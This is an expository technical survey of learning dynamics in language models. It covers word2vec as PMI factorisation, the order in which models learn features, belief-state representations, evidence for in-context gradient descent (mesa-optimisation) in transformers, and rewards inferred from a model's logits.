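In word2vec, each word has a vector $\vec w$ for its own occurrences and a vector $\vec c$ for its occurrences as a neighbour of other words. Training takes a pair of words that occur near each other in the text, along with $k$ false pairs whose second word comes from a random position. It then adjusts the vectors to maximise

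$$\log\sigma(\vec w\cdot\vec c) + k\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(-\vec w\cdot\vec c_N)\right], \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $c_N$ is the random word. This raises the inner product of true pairs and lowers that of false ones.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which inner products are best. Let $P(w,c)$ be the share of all true pairs that consist of $w$ and $c$, and let $P(w)$ and $P(c)$ be the overall shares of the two words. If $x$ is their inner product, the part of the objective that depends on $x$ is

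$$P(w,c)\log\sigma(x) + k\,P(w)P(c)\log\sigma(-x)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^x = P(w,c)/\big(k\,P(w)P(c)\big)$, and therefore

$$\vec w\cdot\vec c = \log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)P(c)} - \log k$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. Averaging PMI over all true pairs gives the ordinary mutual information between paired words. Suppose "dog" and "barked" each fill 1% of positions and together make up 0.2% of pairs. If they were independent, they would make up 0.01% of pairs, so their PMI is $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. With five false pairs for every true one, the best inner product is about 1.4.

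Training word2vec is thus equivalent to factorising a table of PMI values, which means writing it as the product of two smaller matrices. The equivalence is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every inner product to take its best value independently. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, but their vectors had at most 1,000 numbers. The table also contains minus infinity for every pair that never occurs, which no inner product of finite vectors can equal. The derivation shows what word2vec would learn with no limit on its vectors, but not which compressed version of the table it learns in practice.

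### Which concepts word2vec learns first

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for a close approximation of word2vec. They replaced the loss with a polynomial that matches it when the inner products are small, used the same vector for both roles of a word, and weighted the pairs so that an error on any pair costs the same. They proved that the loss then equals

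$$\frac{g}{4}\,\|WW^{\top}-M^{\star}\|^2 + \text{constant}, \qquad M^{\star}_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\frac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

where the rows of $W$ are the word vectors, $P_{ij}$ is the share of pairs that consist of words $i$ and $j$, and $g$ is a constant. (This is the form of $M^\star$ when true and false pairs get the same weights.) For "dog" and "barked" the entry is 1.81. For two words that never occur together it is −2, where the PMI would be minus infinity. If the vectors have $d$ dimensions, the best solution keeps the $d$ eigenvectors of $M^\star$ with the largest eigenvalues, much as the spectral contrastive loss keeps the leading eigenvectors of the augmentation graph.

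From small starting weights, the model learns these eigenvectors one at a time, like the linear model of Barlow Twins. If $\lambda_k$ is an eigenvalue and $s_k^2(0)$ is the starting variance of the vectors along that direction, the model learns the direction at about

$$\tau_k = \frac{1}{\lambda_k}\,\ln\frac{\lambda_k}{s_k^2(0)}$$

With a starting variance of one millionth, an eigenvalue of 4 gives a time of 3.8 and an eigenvalue of 2 gives 7.3.

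Karkada and colleagues trained their model on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The words closest to the leading direction were names such as "Jones", "David" and "Scott", which suggests biography. The next two directions corresponded to government and geography. By the hundredth direction, the closest words, which included "doctor", "bar", "lives" and "disc", no longer had a clear theme.

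These topics come first because an eigenvalue depends on both how many words are in a group and how strongly they are associated. If $n$ words all have the value $m$ with one another and zero with every other word, they produce an eigenvalue of $nm$. A group of 300 names with a value of 0.5 would give 150, while ten violin terms with a value of 1.8 would give 18. Wikipedia contains many biographies, so people's names form a large group. A model trained on a collection of recipes would probably learn other topics first.

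Word vectors can also be used to solve analogies, although the loss has no term for analogies. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The table compares several ways of making vectors of 200 numbers. MEN is a benchmark of how closely pairs of words are related.

| Vectors | Analogies solved | MEN score |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 |
| Trained on the approximate loss | 65.1% | 0.755 |
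| Computed directly from $M^\star$ | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| Computed from PMI, with negative values set to zero | 50.6% | 0.740 |
| Computed from PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 |

The PMI table is the exact optimum for a model with unlimited capacity, yet its best least-squares compression solves hardly any analogies, because fitting the very negative entries for rare pairs uses most of the limited capacity. An objective that is equivalent for an unrestricted model can therefore be a poor guide to what a restricted one learns.

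The results for $M^\star$ are much closer to word2vec, which supports the approximation. Karkada and colleagues proved which solution is best and when each step occurs if the starting vectors line up with the eigenvectors. For random starting vectors, they derived the same times by dropping terms that become small, and they conjecture that this argument can be made rigorous. In ordinary word2vec, the directions mix slightly during training.

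Their theory also suggests where the directions behind analogies come from. The difference between "went" and "going" depends mainly on a few leading eigenvectors, many of them related to history or change over time. As training adds more eigenvectors, the part of this difference that is common to many verbs becomes clearer at first, but noise from later eigenvectors then begins to obscure it. The model thus learns a direction for tense partly because past-tense verbs often appear near words about the past.

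### From neighbouring words to next words

Next-token prediction replaces the neighbouring word with the whole of the preceding text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, describe the training data with a matrix $S$ that has a row for every word and a column for every context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training text and 0 if it never does. Subtracting each column's average gives the centred support matrix

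$$\tilde S = \left(I-\tfrac1V\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}\right)S$$

where $V$ is the number of words and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones.

This matrix ignores how often each word follows a context because those frequencies produce only finite differences between logits, the scores that a language model converts into probabilities. If "ball" follows "the dog chased the" nine times as often as "cat", the best difference between their logits is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If "although" never follows it, the best logit for "although" is minus infinity, so training keeps pushing it down. After very long training, the gaps between seen and unseen words become much larger than the gaps among seen words. Zhao and Thrampoulidis use $\tilde S$ as a proxy for the pattern of these growing gaps. The proxy is provably good in symmetric cases, and experiments support it in others.

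The singular value decomposition splits $\tilde S$ into patterns over words, each paired with a pattern over contexts and a singular value that measures the pair's strength. Suppose the only words are "dog", "shark", "tulip" and "oak", and every context has the form "The organism that … is". Both animals can follow "moves", and both plants can follow "grows roots". Four more contexts, such as "has fur", each allow a different one of the four words. The strongest pattern, with a singular value of $\sqrt3$, separates the animals from the plants. Two weaker patterns, each with a singular value of 1, separate the dog from the shark and the tulip from the oak.

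With a squared-error loss and small starting weights, the time to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its singular value. In this example, the model would learn the difference between animals and plants in about 58% of the time needed for the finer differences. The proof does not cover cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, but in a small experiment, a two-layer transformer learned the distinctions in a similar order. Its predictions distinguished animals from plants by epoch 20 and reflected finer properties, such as "lives in water", between epochs 40 and 200.

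In more varied text, most single patterns had no obvious meaning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis took 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from a collection of children's stories, and the same number from a collection of Wikipedia articles. They recorded whether each word was positive or negative on the five to seven strongest patterns, then grouped words with the same signs. The groups included past-tense verbs, prepositions, proper names, months and numbers. However, seven signs allow 128 groups, and the evidence is a set of word clouds that people interpret by eye. It shows that some groups are meaningful but doesn't measure how many.

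Most of these groups are grammatical, whereas word2vec's leading directions are topics. Zhao and Thrampoulidis attribute this to their small samples and short contexts. The definition of context probably matters too. The word pairs in word2vec record which words occur near each other but not their order, and nearby words tend to share a topic. By contrast, the word right after "she wanted to" is usually a verb, whatever the topic.

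The theory leaves out most of the network. It assumes that each context's vector can be chosen freely during training, ignoring how the architecture connects contexts such as "the dog chased the" and "the dog chased a". It also assumes that vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are words, which is rarely true.

Long contexts are also a problem because most occur only once, even in a huge corpus. If every context occurred once, each column of $S$ would contain a single 1, and the strengths of the patterns over words would depend only on how often each word occurs. Any similarity between "dog" and "wolf" would then have to come from the network's tendency to treat similar contexts alike. Saunshi and colleagues raised much the same objection to the augmentation graph when images never share a view.

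GPT-2, a pretrained transformer from 2019, is only an indirect test. Computing $\tilde S$ for its training text would have taken too much computation, so Zhao and Thrampoulidis grouped the words by the leading directions of GPT-2's own output vectors. Some groups were again meaningful. This shows that a real model's vectors have the expected kind of structure, but not that the support matrix produced it.

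### Simple statistics before complex ones

Transformers also seem to learn simple properties of text before complex ones. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* using Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters whose developers released copies saved throughout training. They generated two kinds of nonsense text. Unigram text has the right frequency of each token but is otherwise random. Bigram text also has the right frequency of each pair of adjacent tokens. A model that has learned only token frequencies will predict unigram text as well as possible, while a model that relies on grammar will do worse because its predictions depend on structure the text lacks.

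Pythia's loss on both kinds of text fell to a low point within about 64 to 256 training steps, reaching it earlier on unigram text. It then rose until about step 1,000, as the models came to rely on more complex patterns. The random starting weights made little difference to the loss curves.

After that, the loss fell again, at least in the larger models. In the 12-billion-parameter model, early copies predicted all positions in the nonsense text about equally well, whereas later copies improved as they read more of it. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the models had begun to infer the statistics of the nonsense text as they read it, an ability called in-context learning. The two changes happened at about the same time, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

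Belrose and colleagues also proved that the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and longer sequences are moments of text, just as means and covariances are moments of pixel values. This links the language result to their experiments on images, in which networks at first classified pictures largely by the means and covariances of the pixels. They did not prove that networks must learn simpler moments first, but argued for it by expanding the loss as a series in which those moments should matter first.

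Other experiments support this. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites work by Chang and colleagues (2024), who trained a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 five times. During training, the model's predictions first matched the frequencies of single tokens, then those of progressively longer sequences.

Earlier evidence comes from an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, trained a two-layer LSTM to predict the next word of Wikipedia text, and separate networks to predict a label for that word, such as its part of speech or the article it came from. At each stage of training, they measured how strongly the language model's representations correlated with those of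 the labelling networks. The correlation was strongest with the part-of-speech network and weakest with the article network, where it also took longest to stabilize.

So this model acquired grammar before topic, the opposite of what one might expect from word2vec's leading directions. The part of speech helps predict every next word, and the last word or two is often enough to determine it. Recognising the topic requires remembering content words over a longer stretch, and Saphra and Lopez suggest that their LSTM got better at this during training. However, the correlations are an indirect measure, and even two copies of the language model with different starting weights reached only about 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match.

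### When a model knows more than its outputs show

Most of the evidence on Pythia's learning order comes from its outputs, and a language model's last step is itself something it has to learn. The network turns a context into a hidden state $h$, then multiplies $h$ by a readout matrix, also known as the unembedding matrix. Each token $v$ has a row $w_v$ in this matrix, and its logit is $h\cdot w_v$. If $h$ and $w_v$ become $h'$ and $w'_v$ at a later stage of training, the logit changes by

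$$h'\cdot w'_v - h\cdot w_v = (h'-h)\cdot w_v + h'\cdot(w'_v-w_v)$$

The first term on the right is zero if the hidden state stays the same, and the second is zero if the readout does.

The output can therefore improve because the hidden state contains more information, because the readout gets better at expressing it, or both.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, separated these possibilities by combining hidden states from one stage of training with readouts from another. After 1,000 training steps, the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters scored "is" higher than "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". When the researchers applied the fully trained readout to the same hidden state, "are" scored higher. Linear probes also showed that the hidden states in this model and a larger one distinguished singular from plural subjects before the models' outputs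 did.

Pythia's readout reorganised most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or from about step 500 to step 1,600. In the same period, the readout's rows began to reflect broad categories of word, such as nouns for animals. This period overlaps with the later part of the rise in Pythia's loss on nonsense text. Belrose and colleagues' curves still reliably show when the outputs changed, but the hidden states may have changed earlier.

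He and colleagues then tested whether the readout's learning speed causes the delay. They trained models of 31 million parameters on the same text from the same starting weights, varying only the readout's learning rate. A higher rate made the readout develop earlier and closed the gap between what the probes found and what the outputs showed, with little effect on the final loss. This is direct causal evidence, but it comes from tiny models that were each trained only once. A probe can also find information that the network does not use.

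### Tracking hidden states

A language model may also need to represent information that doesn't affect its next prediction. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies this with hidden Markov models, which move between states that an observer cannot see and emit a token at each move.

One of their examples repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. It has three states, one for each kind of token it is about to emit. An observer who starts reading partway through doesn't know the current state, but can assign a probability to each. Let the row vector $\eta$ contain these probabilities, which Shai and colleagues call a belief state. When the observer sees token $x$, the best new belief is

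$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

where $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the process, starting in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$.

Suppose all three states are equally likely at first and the observer sees a 0. The fixed 0 always produces this token and the random bit produces it half the time, so the token is twice as likely to have come from the fixed 0. The observer should then assign a probability of two thirds to a 1 coming next and one third to the fixed 0 coming next.

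An observer who has seen 01 knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who has seen 10 cannot tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next, and should consider them equally likely. Both should therefore give 0 and 1 each a probability of one half. But if the next token is a 0, the first observer should then predict another 0, and the second should predict a 1. An observer who had kept only the prediction for the next token could not tell these cases apart.

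A theorem shows that a recurrent network that makes the best possible prediction at every step must keep in its memory everything about the past that helps to predict the whole future, because that memory is its only record of the past. A transformer can access earlier positions, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Shai and colleagues hypothesised that transformers would still represent the belief state somewhere in the residual stream. The residual stream is the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output.

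To test this, they trained a transformer on a process with three states and three tokens. Belief states over three possibilities can be drawn as points in a triangle, and for this process they form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final residual stream to the correct beliefs, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to only 20% of the data still worked on new inputs. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone did not produce the fractal.

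For this process, though, different beliefs also tend to give different next-token predictions, so the network might have been representing only the predictions. A second process emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they are the same, and repeats. It separates beliefs from predictions because many of its 36 distinct belief states give the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these states. Distances between the true beliefs explained them much better ($R^2 = 0.95$) than distances between the next-token predictions did ($R^2 = 0.31$).

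The belief state in this network appeared only in all the layers together, not in any single layer. The final layer only has to predict the next token, so it can drop distinctions that earlier layers still hold. A probe of one layer could therefore miss the belief state.

The theory also does not require beliefs to be readable by a linear map. A transformer built by hand predicts the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear arrangement must therefore come from training or from some bias of the architecture, not from the loss alone.

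These results are strong, but they come from small processes with only three to five states and two or three tokens. In a board game such as Othello, the belief state would be the position on the board. For natural language, it would have to cover the subject, the writer's intentions and much else, which would take more dimensions than a residual stream has. Shai and colleagues expect large models to keep a compressed version, but nobody can compute the correct beliefs for ordinary text to compare with the network's. They did not test, even for the small processes, whether the network uses its beliefs to make predictions.

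## Does a trained model itself optimise something when it runs?

The transformers that Shai and colleagues trained update an estimate of a hidden state as they process their input, while their weights stay fixed. The weights also stay fixed during in-context learning, as when a language model continues a list of English words and their French translations. One explanation is that the network runs a small training procedure on the examples in its prompt. This would be a case of mesa-optimisation, the name Hubinger and colleagues (2019) gave to training that creates an optimiser inside the network.

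A separate claim, about goals, is that a pretrained language model contains a reward function, meaning a score for text that the model acts as if it maximised, and that anyone can calculate this score from the model's outputs.

Both claims can describe behaviour accurately and still be wrong about the mechanism. A calculator that shows 56 for 7 × 8 may have added 7 eight times or looked up the answer in a table, and both descriptions predict the same display. A network computes and uses a quantity only if the quantity is present in its activations and changing it there changes the output in the expected way.

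### One gradient step as an attention layer

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a 2022 paper, showed that one attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, extended this to sequences of vectors $s_1, s_2, \dots$ in which a fixed but unknown matrix turns each vector into the next. A learner can estimate the matrix by minimising

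$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\|s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\|^2$$

At $\Phi = 0$ the gradient is $-\sum_{t'} s_{t'+1}s_{t'}^{\top}$. One step of size $\eta$ therefore gives $\Phi = \eta\sum_{t'} s_{t'+1}s_{t'}^{\top}$, and the prediction for the next vector is

$$\Phi s_t = \eta\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1}\,(s_{t'}^{\top}s_t)$$

An attention layer computes a query for the current position and a key and a value for each position it can attend to. It then adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. In linear attention the weight is the inner product of key and query, whereas standard attention puts the inner products through a softmax, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1. If the query is $s_t$, the keys are $s_{t'}$ and the values are $\eta s_{t'+1}$, linear attention outputs exactly the prediction above.

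In the sequence 1, 2, 4, each number is double the last. The gradient of the loss at $\Phi = 0$ is −(2×1 + 4×2) = −10, so a step of size 0.2 gives $\Phi = 2$ and a prediction of 8. The attention layer also gets 8, by computing 0.2 × (2×(1×4) + 4×(2×4)), but it never stores $\Phi$ or evaluates the loss. The layer's computation can equally be described as a weighted sum of past continuations, so a single layer is weak evidence that a network contains an optimiser.

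A single step also works only if its size suits the sequence. For 2, 4, 8, the same layer predicts 64 instead of 16. Von Oswald and colleagues show that several layers can correct this by first computing

$$\left(SS^{\top}+\tfrac1\lambda I\right)^{-1}s_t$$

where the columns of $S$ are the earlier inputs and $1/\lambda$ sets a small penalty on large $\Phi$. This preconditioning divides the current input by the size of the past data. One gradient step then gives the least-squares answer, and each extra layer can improve the approximation.

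For the sequence 1, 2, 4 with no penalty, the preconditioned input is 4/5 = 0.8, because 1² + 2² = 5. Repeating the update $x \leftarrow x + 0.1(4-5x)$ from zero approaches this value, giving 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75. The corresponding predictions are 4, 6, 7 and 7.5, which approach 8. If each layer of a network performs one such update, it is more natural to call the network an optimiser, because each layer reduces the error that the previous one left.

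### Tests on trained transformers

To see whether training produces such algorithms, von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next vector in artificial sequences. They generated each sequence with a new random matrix, so a network could not succeed by memorising one matrix.

The first experiment used a single layer of linear attention whose input already paired each vector with the one before it. The trained weights had the same block pattern as the construction. The layer's outputs almost exactly matched those of one gradient step with a learned step size and a learned starting matrix.

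Networks with six such layers were harder to interpret. Sixteen numbers per attention head, instead of 3,200, were enough to describe the trained weights, and averaging this compressed version with the original weights hardly changed the loss. But the compressed formula did not look like the multi-layer algorithm, so the researchers used linear probes. The probes decoded both the next vector and the preconditioned input more accurately in deeper layers and with longer contexts, as expected if the networks were running that algorithm.

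Standard transformers receive one vector at a time, so they have to form the pairs themselves. In the trained networks, a probe could recover the previous vector almost perfectly from the first layer's output at the current position. The researchers then replaced individual softmax attention layers with linear ones trained to reproduce their outputs. When the input vectors had enough dimensions, replacing any layer except the first barely affected the loss.

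That result counts against a rival explanation, the induction head, which is a circuit that finds the past input most similar to the current one and copies what came after it. An induction head relies on the softmax to single out one match, and its predictions get worse as the dimension of the vectors increases.

The prediction errors also fit the multi-layer algorithm. As the context grew, the errors of transformers with three and seven attention layers fell almost exactly as the algorithm's errors did with three and seven steps. The researchers had tuned the algorithm's settings for accuracy, not to imitate the transformers. Still, a different algorithm of similar accuracy could produce the same error curves.

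A mistake that the trained networks share with least squares is better evidence. The researchers gave the networks an unfamiliar task, a list of inputs each followed by its label ($x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on). A network that pairs every vector with its successor will correctly pair $x_1$ with $y_1$, but it will also pair $y_1$ with $x_2$, which are unrelated. Least squares fitted to all these pairs gets worse for the first few examples before it improves, and so did the transformers. Putting a specially trained separator token between the examples improved accuracy considerably.

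Together these results are strong evidence that these networks fit a linear model as they process their input. But von Oswald and colleagues describe their setting as a toy model, and its sequences lack the deep hierarchical structure of language.

### When training finds this solution

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved that training can produce the one-step construction. They studied a single layer of linear attention and sequences $x_{t+1} = Wx_t$, where $W$ multiplies each coordinate by a complex number of absolute value 1. The proof requires the weights to start in a particular diagonal pattern and certain averages over the first vector's coordinates to be zero. The second condition holds if the coordinates are independent draws from the same distribution with mean zero and finite moments. The gradients that would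 mix coordinates then vanish, and training converges to a layer that performs one step of gradient descent starting from zero.

Even under these conditions, the resulting optimiser can predict badly, because it has to use one step size for every sequence. Let $m$ be the squared size of a coordinate, which stays constant along a sequence. In long sequences, one step on the average loss recovers a fraction $\eta m$ of the correct value, so training minimises $\mathbb{E}[m(1-\eta m)^2]$. The best step size is

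$$\eta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m^2]}{\mathbb{E}[m^3]} = \frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2}$$

if the first vector is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $m$ is $\sigma^2$, so on average the layer predicts only a fifth of the correct value. Zheng and colleagues proved this and confirmed it in simulations. If the first vector instead has a single non-zero coordinate, always of the same size, one step size suits every sequence and the predictions converge to the right answer.

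When every sequence starts with a vector of ones, the data do not meet the condition. Zheng and colleagues proved that the trained model then does not implement plain gradient descent on the least-squares loss. In their simulations, the weights became dense matrices with strong diagonals, and they interpret these weights as implementing a form of preconditioned gradient descent.

That interpretation is hard to refute. If $G$ is the gradient at zero, the remaining weights compute $-AGBx_t$ for some matrices $A$ and $B$. If any two matrices count as preconditioning, the interpretation fits whatever $A$ and $B$ training produces. It becomes testable only if it includes a prediction about $A$ and $B$.

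### Evidence from pretrained language models

The 2022 paper hypothesised that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that even if some weights can simulate gradient descent, this does not show that pretraining on text produces them. Researchers in the earlier experiments had trained transformers directly on the kind of task they tested them on, such as linear regression. Von Oswald and colleagues later trained networks on next-token prediction alone, but still used sequences from a narrow family of rules.

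Shen and colleagues looked for signs of gradient descent in the language model LLaMA-7B. If the model followed the original construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in its key and query matrices would be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer zeros. This is only weak evidence against gradient descent, because rotating the coordinates of a network's internal vectors could fill in the zeros without changing what the network computes.

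Another model, GPT-J, kept roughly the same in-context accuracy at classifying news articles while its weights changed steadily over a stretch of training. The ability therefore doesn't depend on one exact setting of the weights, so a proof about one setting would not explain it.

Their main argument is that the order of the examples should make no difference if the model is performing gradient descent on a batch, which averages over them. But LLaMA-7B's output probabilities changed when the researchers presented the same eight labelled news articles in ten different orders. This rules out an exact equivalence with gradient descent on the whole batch, but not every kind of inner fitting. Von Oswald and colleagues' transformers should also be sensitive to order, because reordering the examples changes which label they wrongly pair with which input.

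Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with actual fine-tuning of all or parts of LLaMA-7B. The two methods changed the model's output distribution differently, and their relative performance varied with the dataset and the number of examples. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. Both models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

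*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly reports overwhelming evidence that transformers can solve simple supervised tasks through mesa-optimisation, but very little investigation of more complex tasks. It also calls for more rigorous ways to distinguish mesa-optimisation from other kinds of in-context learning.

### A reward function in the logits

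In reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and an agent learns to maximise it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. To apply this to language, researchers treat the text so far as the agent's situation and the next token as its action.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes pretraining as behaviour cloning, or copying recorded actions without inferring a reward. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) recasts one inverse reinforcement learning method as ordinary next-token training plus a term that regularises it across successive steps. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary next-token training already solves an inverse reinforcement learning problem.

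Their argument supposes that a writer wants a high total reward but also likes to keep her choices varied, with $\alpha$ setting how much variety matters. After text $s$, the best such writer chooses token $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for $a$ plus the value of the best writing that can follow. The value of a text is $V(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$. If $s'$ is the text after adding $a$, the reward for that token must be

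$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s')$$

A language model turns its logits into probabilities with the same exponential formula. Finding the $Q$ that makes the writer's text most probable is therefore the same problem as next-token training, and the logits solve it. Substituting them for $Q$ gives what Li and colleagues call the endogenous reward:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability. Over a complete response, the intermediate values cancel, and the total is

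$$\alpha\log\pi(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt}) + V(\text{prompt})$$

Ranking two answers to the same prompt by this reward is therefore the same as ranking them by probability. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.002 and another 0.001, the first answer's reward is $0.69\alpha$ higher, even if the first is a popular misconception and the second is correct.

The formula also works for a network with random weights, whose random output is optimal for the reward calculated from its own logits. So the existence of such a reward is not evidence of what a model learned in training. Training matters only because it makes the probabilities, and therefore the reward, depend on what people wrote.

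### How useful the reward is

Li and colleagues tested the reward on RM-Bench, a set of paired responses in which one is better. The reward was higher for the better response 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the best of four models trained on preference data. Three methods that prompt the same language model to judge the responses scored between 44.2% and 64.6%. The reward was most accurate on chat (84.7%) but about as accurate as guessing on the hardest pairs (49.4%). The language model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already tuned to follow instructions, so the reward may not come from next-token prediction on raw text.

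The rankings also depended on the instructions. The reward matched academic preferences 76.9% of the time with a prompt for academic answers, but only 32.0% of the time with a prompt for literature and art. This makes the reward adaptable, but it's hard to reconcile with the model having a single fixed goal.

In another test, Li and colleagues used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, by reinforcement learning. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. They also prove that the upper limit on the model's error grows with the square of the response length before this training, but in proportion to the length afterwards. They assume that the training text comes from the optimal writer described above. Reducing the upper limit also does not guarantee that the error itself falls.

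A simpler explanation for the improvement would be that reinforcement learning makes the model commit to answers it already favours. The total reward is the log-probability of the response, so a model that maximises it will always give its most probable answer. This can help in mathematics even if nothing inside the model represents a reward. Li and colleagues compared the trained model only with the original one, so they can't distinguish this effect from the one in their theorem. It would be useful to compare the trained model with the original model combined with a search for its most probable answers.

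### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A basic difficulty with inverse reinforcement learning is that different rewards can produce identical behaviour. Let $u(s)$ be any function of the text so far, called a potential, and define a new reward

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + u(s') - u(s)$$

For example, let $u$ be 10 when the text has just reached the word "dog" and 0 otherwise. The new reward adds 10 for writing "dog" and subtracts 10 at the next token. If $u$ is zero for the prompt and for every finished response, each complete response has the same total reward as before. Two writers, one with each reward, would therefore make the same choices, even though the new reward seems to favour "dog". This change is called potential shaping, and Li and colleagues cite Ng and colleagues (1999) for the general result that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

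The values $V$ in the endogenous reward are a potential of this kind. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even complete knowledge of the writer's choices would not be enough to recover her true reward, so their guarantee covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

The reward for an individual token is even less certain, because the training loss does not determine it. Adding a constant $c(s)$ to every logit after text $s$ changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, but it changes the token's reward by $c(s)-c(s')$, where $s'$ is $s$ followed by that token. Comparisons between complete responses avoid this problem, but they still assume that people write what they value, and a writer who repeats a common error out of habit produces the same text as one who prefers the error.

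Rewards that come from probabilities can also depend too much on wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied a related case in which researchers fine-tune a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The implicit reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\beta$ is a constant. An explicit reward model starts from the same network but calculates the score as a weighted sum of the hidden representation of the whole response.

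In one experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit models to rank responses that agreed with a statement above those that disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still had an accuracy of 1, but the implicit models fell to about 0.02, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

A one-token example shows part of the reason. Suppose a model's hidden representations are fixed and it is trained to prefer "yes" to "no". The update changes only the readout rows for those two tokens, so the model does not learn to prefer "sure" to "never". With longer responses, raising the probability of one word can also lower the probability of a synonym in a similar context, which may be why accuracy fell below chance.

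The 0.02 figure does not apply to Li and colleagues' reward, which needs no preference training or reference model. Implicit reward models also matched or outperformed explicit ones when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code. But Li and colleagues' reward and implicit reward models both depend on the probability of a response's exact words, so they can rank one sentence above another with the same meaning.

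Accurate rankings do not show that a model pursues the reward, either. Razin and colleagues trained implicit reward models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. On new networks, the models ranked correct routes above incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy but generated no correct routes. Training can raise a correct response's reward by doubling its probability, yet leave that probability close to zero.

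### Interventions that could separate description from mechanism

By replacing layers, Von Oswald and colleagues showed that linear attention can substitute for most of their softmax layers, but they did not show that the predictions depend on the quantities their probes decoded. A more direct test would be to edit one of the stored pairs after the first layer. In the sequence 1, 2, 4, a network that fits a rule should have stored the pairs 1→2 and 2→4 by the time it predicts 8. If a researcher changed the second pair to 2→6, least squares would give a multiplier of 14/5 = 2.8 and a prediction of 11.2. There would be no reason to expect this answer from a network that had merely recognised a familiar doubling sequence.

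The equivalent test for a language model would be to change its stored French translation of one English word and see how its translation of another word changes. This test is weaker because nobody knows what loss the model would be minimising or how much the second translation should change.

The endogenous reward fails one such test, at least for individual tokens. Changing the constant in the logits changes the inferred rewards but not which tokens the model chooses, so the model's behaviour cannot depend on those rewards. The formula also takes the finished logits as input, so the network can produce its output without calculating the reward.

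A model that used a reward would have to represent how good a possible continuation is before choosing the tokens that lead to it. Researchers could look for this representation, change it for one continuation, and check whether the model becomes more or less likely to choose the tokens that lead there. The test would be most informative when reaching the continuation requires a sequence of tokens that is rare in the training text, because a model that only imitates could also choose a common sequence.

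## What do probes and sparse autoencoders show about the learned features?

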